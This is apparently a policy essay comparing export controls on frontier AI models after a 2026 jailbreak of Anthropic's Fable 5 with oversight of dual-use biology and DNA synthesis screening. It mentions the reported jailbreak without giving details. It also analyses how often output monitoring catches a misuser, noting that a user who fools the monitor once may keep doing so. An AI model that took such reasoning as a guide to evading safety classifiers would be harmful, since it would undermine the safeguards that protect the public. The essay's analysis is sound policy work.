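A buyer can also use decomposition by dividing a purchase among sellers. A weapons programme that needs ten unlisted machines could order each from a different firm. Every order would look plausible, and the guidance doesn't oblige any seller to find out what the others have sold. One red flag concerns quantity, as when a customer orders enough parts for 100 military vehicles in a country that has only two. But the seller can notice this only because the whole quantity is in one order.

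The government may see more of the project than any one seller does, through intelligence, tips and licence applications, and it can warn sellers with an "is informed" letter. But unlisted machines seldom need a licence, so officials may have no applications to compare until a seller becomes suspicious.

If a buyer orders one machine from each of ten sellers, and each seller independently has a 5% chance of spotting something odd, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But BIS's guidance allows a suspicious seller to turn the order down. If that seller tells nobody, the other nine still ship their machines, and the buyer can look for the tenth elsewhere.

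## What happened when export controls were applied to an AI model in June 2026?

Until the summer of 2026, US export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. On June 12 the Commerce Department extended them to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by sending the company an "is informed" letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls lasted 18 days and raised the question of whether a company exports something when its model answers a foreigner.

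### From release to return

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. The government then learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused.

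At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that controls on staff could shut out some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem.

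US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them in real time, so it cut off everyone. The company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

Checking passports at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers note that requests also reach a model through internal tools, autonomous agents and other software that companies build on it. A bank in Chicago might send all its requests through one account, in which case Anthropic could not tell whether the employee asking was a US citizen or a Canadian on a work visa.

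Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, sent on June 26, in which Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. For a few days, these organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the more heavily safeguarded one remained unavailable to the public. This difference in access makes more sense given that officials knew who the organisations were.

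Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

### A ground, a test and a remedy that didn't match

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could gain access to the models. The legal ground was therefore the models' end use. But Anthropic had to apply the control by users' nationality, and the dispute was resolved with a better classifier, which screens requests and outputs.

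Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone works for military intelligence. Suppose that 200 million foreign nationals had access to Fable 5 and that 2,000 of them worked for the services Lutnick had in mind. The order would have cut off about 100,000 other people for each target, and it would have missed any US citizen those services had recruited.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique regardless of the user's nationality. This was a better match for the danger than a restriction based on nationality, because anyone who learned the technique could have used it, including a foreign intelligence service working through an American front company.

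It is less clear how serious the danger was. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested weaker models on the same tasks and found that several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried on that task could do the same. If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave people almost no help with misuse beyond what other models already offered.

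S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Kessler said that assessing models is the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, however, researchers from that centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had included no specific details of the concern.

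Part of the problem was that nobody had an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it.

### Is an answer an export?

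Exporting ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the country. US law also recognises a deemed export, which occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in Texas who shows a Brazilian colleague the controlled design of a machine has exported it to Brazil under this rule. A release has to reveal the technology, so the dispute over Fable 5 is largely about what a user learns from using it.

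Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

| Possible controlled item | Does a foreign user receive it? | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it up | No, they stay on the provider's servers | A control would reach Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users |
| A particular answer | Yes | The answer must itself be controlled technology |
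| Access to the running model | The user gets answers but not the model | BIS has long treated remote use as a service |

The letter named the models and restricted access to them, which is the hardest of the three to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that companies rely widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website.

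Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access to it. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the source code.

The government's best reply is that access to a model can transfer something close to the technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version that computers run, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is fair, though distillation may be much easier to automate. But because distillation takes so many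 questions, it justifies a limit on mass querying far better than a ban on a student who asks ten.

Another theory, which Rozenshtein raised, applies the export rules to individual answers from a model. The rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explained how to build a controlled tool for breaking into networks, the explanation might count as technology, and the user would plainly have received it, which avoids the argument about release. But this theory doesn't support what Commerce did in June, because the letter identified no such answers and no controlled items that they would help to make. Under this theory, a provider could comply by screening outputs, so Rozenshtein argues that a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

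Commerce's choice of legal provisions raised further legal questions. The rule on military intelligence covers users from particular countries, but Commerce's letter applied to every foreign person, including Danes and Canadians. Mayer Brown's lawyers call that reach unprecedented, although they accept that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing military misuse. Lutnick also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that this power requires. They also asked whether unrestricted models could do the same things as the restricted ones.

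Speed is the other argument for the government. If Fable 5 had been giving hostile services a usable weapon, months of rulemaking would have been far too slow, whereas a letter takes effect at once. Kessler said BIS doesn't need formal approval from other departments to send one. A licence requirement also allows exceptions, as the June 26 letter showed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, though he wanted outside assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions.

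Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. The objections seem stronger on access itself, mainly because BIS would have to abandon a position it has published three times.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on June 23. The company claimed that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that a model's answers are informational materials, which US sanctions law protects from some controls.

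Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question or on whether access is an export.

The government can therefore still threaten to use export controls this way again. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give officials early access to new models. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

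### Controlling remote use through the chips

In November 2026 BIS restricted one kind of remote use without having to call it an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on November 19. A seller now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined computing power. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

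The rule still controls the shipment of chips, and it treats the remote customer as part of a chip's end use. It also covers later changes of use. For example, a Japanese data centre that bought chips to serve local banks would need a licence to start renting them to a Chinese AI laboratory above the threshold. In the same document, BIS formally removed model weights from its control list. It had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that entry.

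Congress may settle more of the question. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports. Critics of the June order cite it as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is reasonable evidence for their view but not proof, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

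The House and Senate bills differ in whether they might cover AI assistants. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person's access, through any network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. That could include using a chatbot if the model counts as such an item. The Senate version, as summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, covers only cloud infrastructure (rented computing power) and only users connected with countries such as China. It would probably not cover someone abroad who asks Fable a question.

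Neither version was law in early December. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One contains language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version. That language is aimed at Chinese firms that use advanced chips in overseas data centres, so it may leave the status of an AI model's answers as unclear as it was in June.

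### How answering differs from exporting

A lathe-maker can check a doubtful order with a few phone calls. Even at five minutes each, checking the nationality of 200 million chatbot users would take more than 8,000 people working for a year. There is also less time for checks, because chatbot users expect a reply in seconds, while a lathe-maker's customers expect to wait weeks for a machine.

Anthropic can monitor how customers use its models, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, as it does with Mythos. Exporters of physical goods find it harder to monitor use after a sale. A lathe-maker rarely sees its machine again, and a chip-maker has to predict who will use its chips. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), applicants for certain chip licences must list the remote users they expect from China, Russia and several other places, and the buyer must screen its customers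 rigorously.

An AI provider can therefore decide more than once. Suppose a harmful project needs *n* answers, and each one gives the provider an independent chance *q* of noticing. The chance that the user gets everything unnoticed is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 5%, a project that needs 40 answers escapes notice about 13% of the time, while one that needs a single answer escapes 95% of the time. The 13% figure is too low, because a user who has fooled the monitor once will probably fool it again. Still, an exporter is always closer to the single-answer case, because goods such as a lathe arrive complete. A provider faces that case only when one answer can do the damage, so those answers need the strictest screening before release.

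The provider loses this advantage if the weights leave its servers, so requiring a licence at the moment of export makes sense for weights. For answers, BIS could instead attach conditions to access, such as monitoring and a duty to report suspicious accounts. Honest users would lose some privacy, and Anthropic says that even its 30-day rule causes real problems with customers.

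## What does oversight of dual-use biology judge?

Export officials judge a transfer from a seller to a buyer. A biologist may not need a transfer, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of a dangerous organism from a tiny sample, and other laboratories can learn the method from a published paper. Governments have therefore tried to control biology at the equivalent of every point where an AI provider can act. A treaty bans work according to its purpose, and funding agencies examine proposals before research begins. Officials and journals have disagreed over what scientists may publish, and the FBI checks the people who handle the most dangerous organisms.

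### A treaty that depends on purpose

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promise never to make, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Because the treaty uses this criterion instead of a list of banned organisms, the same bacterium is legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant, and the ban covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972.

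Inspectors can at least check types and quantities. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, but doctors use minute doses to relax muscles. A state with kilograms of it could not plausibly claim that it was for medical use.

UN inspectors used this kind of reasoning in Iraq after the Gulf War. They found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, supposedly for hospitals. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was nearly two centuries' supply. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive weapons programme. But the inspectors could demand records and enter sites under the Gulf War ceasefire, and the Convention gives nobody such powers.

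Even with inspectors, the criterion would be hard to verify. The treaty allows protective work, and a state that tests a vaccine against a biological weapon needs some of the agent. Its defensive laboratory may have the same organisms, equipment and staff as an offensive one. Quantity is also a weak sign of purpose, since a small stock can become a large one within days or weeks. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly under civilian cover. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to detect cheating and would expose company secrets.

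The criterion therefore defines the offence well but is little help in identifying who commits it. Anthropic's rule on security testing has the same weakness, because it depends on whether the owner has given permission, which the company usually can't see.

### Asking what an experiment could produce

Reviewers of dual-use research mostly assume that the scientist means well. They ask what the experiment could produce, and whether an accident or misuse of the result by someone else could cause a disaster.

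In a 2001 study, Australian researchers who wanted to control mice as pests created a mousepox strain that could defeat vaccines. A check on their purpose would have found nothing wrong. Yet the study led to fears that terrorists might do something similar with smallpox, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

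The US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report after committee chairman and geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven "experiments of concern", which it defined by their effects. They included making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen more contagious and helping it to evade detection. The committee wanted reviewers to discuss such experiments before anyone carried them out. It also proposed a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that year.

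*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes similar later proposals from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, and review procedures that three large British research funders adopted in 2005. It adds that there was little public explanation of how anyone carried out such assessments in practice.

### The fight over two bird-flu papers

The advisory board's hardest case came in 2011, after the experiments were finished, when only their output could still be controlled. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, which are a common model for human flu. H5N1 sometimes kills people but does not spread easily among them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had supported the work.

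In December 2011 the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The US government hoped to share those details with scientists and health officials who had a legitimate need for them, which would have been a form of trusted access. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified across many countries, or for stopping recipients from passing the details on. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay.

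The board reversed its advice in March, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing more about the risks and benefits. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. One argument for publication was that health officials could watch for similar changes in wild viruses. According to two of the sources GAO reviewed, the discovery was also significant for that reason. According to another, published in 2023, such work on bird flu had not led directly to any approved vaccine or drug.

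The Dutch government also treated sending Fouchier's manuscript to *Science* in the United States as an export of controlled technology. He objected but applied for a licence, received it in April 2012 and published in June. His employer, Erasmus MC, argued in court that he had never needed one, since the export rules exempt basic scientific research and public information. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that neither exemption applied. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish.

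The controls on publication came too late to work well. By the time the board gave its advice, Fouchier had already discussed his results at a conference, and reviewers and colleagues had copies of the manuscripts. Withholding the details would have required all of them to cooperate. An AI provider that screens an output can withhold it more easily, because the only copy is on the provider's machines until the model displays it.

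Flu researchers meanwhile stopped this kind of work voluntarily. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed in January 2013, a month before the US government released new rules for research on certain dangerous pathogens, including H5N1.

### From fifteen agents to any agent

In March 2012, during the dispute, the US government adopted a policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. The policy listed 15 agents and toxins and seven effects, much like those in the Fink report. A project needed special review only if it combined a listed agent with a listed effect, which made 105 possible combinations. Reviewers then decided whether the results could be directly misapplied. A 2014 policy also required universities and other institutions to review such work. According to *The Evolution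 of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, both policies would have covered the H5N1 studies.

But officials still worried about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that in October 2014 the government stopped new funding for studies that would make influenza and two other kinds of virus more deadly or contagious. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called this "really excellent news". In 2017 new guidance led to a special department-level review for projects expected to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

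A broader policy followed in May 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) says it expanded the number of studies that needed special review, though by less than an earlier draft would have. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered that the policy be replaced. In September, Reason (2025) reported that critics of this research were complaining that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

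The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on July 20, 2026, replacing the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The new policy applies to federally funded research and has four categories.

| Category | What it covers | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
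| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that could potentially produce a listed outcome, and could seriously harm society | Allowed only after independent review to ensure that it isn't dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Research involving entities of concern | Work in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Work that could reasonably threaten health, safety or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

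The seven outcomes are making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or evade detection, making it hardier or easier to spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making a population more susceptible to it, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

"Seeks" refers to what the scientist wants the experiment to do, and the scientist's ultimate purpose makes little difference. A researcher who makes a virus more contagious to prepare a vaccine seeks a listed outcome just as much as a weapon-maker does. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, but the policy gives no formula.

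Scientists must state in writing whether their proposed work falls into either gain-of-function category, and their institution must certify the application. If the work may be dangerous, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts analyze its risks and benefits. Before the government funds it, they must also write a plan to keep it from becoming the prohibited kind. A single federal board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If the research later appears to meet the definition of dangerous work, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

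After a violation, both the scientist and the institution can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funds for up to five years. Violations include deliberate false statements as well as failure to recognise and report an unexpected danger. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, warns of possible liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

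The federal board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare no concern. At least three in four false statements would therefore go unaudited, although the funding agencies must also check proposals themselves. Cautious institutions will probably still send doubtful projects to the board, because a five-year ban is much worse than a 90-day review.

### What changes when there is no list?

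With a list, scientists can tell in advance whether a rule applies to them, but the rule misses every organism that isn't listed. The 2026 policy closes that gap by covering any biological agent that can cause harm. In that respect it resembles a catch-all export control, though it applies based on what the work might produce rather than what a buyer intends.

The bacterium that causes tuberculosis was not among the 15 agents named in 2012, but drug resistance is one of the listed outcomes, and researchers often study resistance by changing bacteria. In July 2025, after NIH applied the executive order's similar definition, Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better tuberculosis and HIV treatment, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Twelve had been flagged for possible resistance to treatment or evasion of detection. The group said that most used common techniques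 to study how the bacterium resists drugs, persists or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it.

Without a list, reviewers also have to estimate probabilities. Research is potentially dangerous if experts would expect a listed outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", while prohibited research may have a "substantial risk" of one. Suppose experts put the chance of creating a drug-resistant strain at 3%. That is arguably more than trivial, so the project would need review, but the policy doesn't establish whether the risk is substantial enough for a ban. If one reviewer sets the limit at 1% and another at 10%, they will reach opposite decisions even if they agree about the biology.

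The size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. The policy also requires reviewers to consider harm to society, but lets them decide how to combine size and probability.

Purely computational work is outside the ban unless it involves an entity of concern. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, explains that a scientist may design a new biological agent on a computer, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous biology. An interagency group will monitor the field instead. So the policy doesn't stop a researcher from using an AI model to help design an agent, and the next control may be the company that sells the DNA.

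Most private research also falls outside this oversight. Institutions with federal life-science funding must file a yearly report on any privately funded work in either gain-of-function category. The government only encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight, but says that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

### How many projects did reviewers flag?

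According to GAO, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list between December 2017 and June 2024. It referred only four projects for department-level review of enhanced pandemic pathogens between 2018 and July 2025. Three went ahead after researchers changed them or removed parts, and the department did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, reviewers recommended changes but found no safer way to answer the same scientific question.

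Four referrals in about seven years could mean that dangerous projects are rare, that the definition was too narrow, or that reviewers missed some. Researchers may also have dropped risky experiments before anyone counted them. At one NIH institute, when a committee identifies such work, researchers can go to departmental review, remove the risky part or submit a new proposal.

Officials identified far more projects under the executive order's broader definition. Treatment Action Group reports that NIH suspended more than 40 awards in the summer of 2025 and flagged another 172 for possible suspension. These came to more than 50 times the number of projects referred in the previous seven years. The pathogens can't have changed that much, so nearly all of the difference must come from the definition and how cautiously officials applied it.

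NIH officials also disagreed over which projects to report. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might be dangerous and then "inappropriately" shortened the list by judging which ones really were. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. The Washington Post, as cited by Treatment Action Group, reported that his order added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

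NIH defended the pause as temporary, with a final decision to come later under the new policy. That is a reasonable argument for a short pause, since a risky experiment can't be undone. But a year later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* still kept the identified work paused. In late November 2026, after the government's November 17 deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed NIH's detailed guidance as pending.

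There is little systematic evidence on whether reviewers usually agree. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) notes this gap and uses detailed expert reviews of projects to study the question. The 12–6 vote on Fouchier's paper and the dispute at NIH are only individual cases, and controversial ones, but GAO's interviews also suggest that experts disagree. Seven of eight experts said gain-of-function research of concern could pose safety and security risks, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Reviewers may therefore agree that an experiment is risky and still disagree about whether to allow it.

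*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a survey of US institutions that suggests how common such work is under the older rules. In government, 28 of 54 respondents said their workplace did what they considered dual-use research of concern, compared with 5 of 29 in commercial organisations. Workplaces with larger safety teams were more likely to report it. The survey can't show whether they do more dangerous research or are better at recognising it, and either may be true.

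### Scientists' objections and the government's case

Many scientists accept oversight but object to vague rules. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* warned in 2023 that unless the government defined which experiments needed review, many unnecessary reviews would obstruct critical research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) made a similar complaint about the new policy, saying that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous and the penalties for getting it wrong are high.

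Lipsitch welcomed the 2014 pause and wants stricter controls, but even he says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the 2026 policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. His uncertainty seems justified because agencies are still writing the guidance that will define "substantial".

The other main objection is that the ban will stop research that protects people. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM says the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat disease. Treatment Action Group compares the speculative danger of the suspended studies with a disease that it says killed 1.3 million people in the previous year.

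The government replies that for some experiments the potential benefits clearly do not outweigh the risks. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presents the explicit prohibition as a way to protect American lives. The policy makes exceptions for essential medicines and for defences against biological weapons, and allows faster review in emergencies. These provisions partly answer the objection, but basic research on tuberculosis may be years away from any medicine, so researchers would have trouble showing that it qualifies.

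The case for a ban is strongest for a few experiments that could create a pandemic virus, because one escape could kill more people than the research is likely to save. It is much weaker for routine work on widespread, treatable bacteria. A single broad definition makes it harder to regulate the two differently.

### Vetting the people in the laboratory

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In response, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", the organisms and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to health or agriculture. Laboratories that hold them must register, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access.

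The FBI's check is mostly a search of records. It excludes people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, illegal drug users, people a court has committed to a mental institution and citizens of states the US government accuses of sponsoring terrorism, among others. Since 2013, employers have also had to assess the suitability of anyone who works with the most dangerous agents and to keep monitoring them. These checks don't apply to biologists in general, because the programme covers only the possession, use and transfer of listed agents and toxins (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025).

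The anthrax letters show the limits of vetting. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

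If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the anthrax attacks, a check of his identity or declared use would have found nothing false. He had a security clearance, a respected employer and a legitimate need to handle anthrax. He also kept working at the institute for years after the attacks, under the stricter checks that followed them. He would have been an approved person committing a crime with approved material, the case that trusted access for AI models handles worst.

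Better vetting might still have helped. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts who studied Ivins's medical records concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a clearance and that officials could have found it. But the panel already knew whom the FBI blamed and what to look for. Applying the same standard to thousands of laboratory workers would exclude many harmless people with similar histories and might discourage others from seeking treatment.

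The investigation also harmed Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute. The FBI wrongly pursued him for years before it focused on Ivins. The government later cleared him and paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

In 2009 the biosecurity advisory board advised against a national programme of more intensive personnel checks, like those used for people who work with nuclear weapons. This was partly because it found little evidence that such measures could predict who would become a threat. It preferred to strengthen each laboratory's habit of watching for worrying behaviour and reporting it. Colleagues can notice changes that no database records, but they have to be willing to report someone they know on a suspicion that will usually be wrong.

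## What has the screening of DNA orders shown?

A scientist who designs a virus on a computer still needs DNA to make it, and laboratories often order DNA online. The customer sends a sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and a company makes the DNA and ships it. Vaccine developers depend on this service, and someone trying to build a pathogen could use it too.

Commercial DNA synthesis is the closest real-world comparison to an AI assistant. A synthesis company gets a request from a stranger, judges the content and the customer, and decides whether to deliver. Its job is easier in one respect, because each order gives the exact DNA sequence to be made and the company can know the output by reading the request.

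In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) trace part of the concern to 2006, when a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. In 2009 five large providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common way to screen orders.

### Checking the sequence and the customer

Screening software compares each order with databases of known hazards. It flags a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Most programs look for similar sequences as well as identical ones, so they should still flag a slightly altered gene.

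The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set out its screening rules in the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Federally funded researchers had to buy from providers that followed it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), providers had to screen orders, check the customers behind flagged ones, report orders that might be illegitimate, keep records, protect their data and declare that they were doing all this.

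*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a plan to screen DNA orders in two stages. From April 2025, providers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, against US lists of dangerous and export-controlled agents. From October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50 nucleotides, and providers would also check for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a listed organism. Providers would also need a way to detect short pieces that could be assembled into something dangerous.

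If a university laboratory orders part of a toxin gene to develop an antidote, the software flags the order, but the provider can still ship it after establishing that the laboratory has a legitimate use. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking licences and the institution's authorisation for riskier orders, and consulting its biosafety officer. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the provider should report the order. The framework waived the customer check for flagged sequences with no known risk, such as a harmless gene from a dangerous bacterium.

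The laboratory might pass the DNA to someone else, so the US health department, HHS, recommends that customers as well as providers verify each recipient of a flagged sequence and keep a record of the transfer.

The industry's own protocol puts more weight on the customer. According to SynBioBeta, IGSC members review the person and organisation behind an order. They supply sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins only to verified government laboratories, universities and companies that can show they are doing legitimate research. They also refuse to sell to distributors and resellers, which avoids some of the uncertainty exporters face about the final user.

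The framework's approach spares most honest customers from having to explain their orders, because those orders match nothing. But the customer check depends on the sequence check, so if the software misses a hazard, nobody asks who the buyer is. Reviewing every customer closes that gap but means more questions for people ordering harmless DNA. An insider at a respected laboratory could still pass both checks.

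Providers also have to keep their screening working. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from a US research consortium, notes that companies had to show they could screen orders before joining the IGSC, but did not have to be retested afterwards.

### Is screening mandatory?

Screening still isn't required for most buyers. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards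 and Technology (NIST) has verified.

| Place | Main rule in December 2026 | Is screening mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
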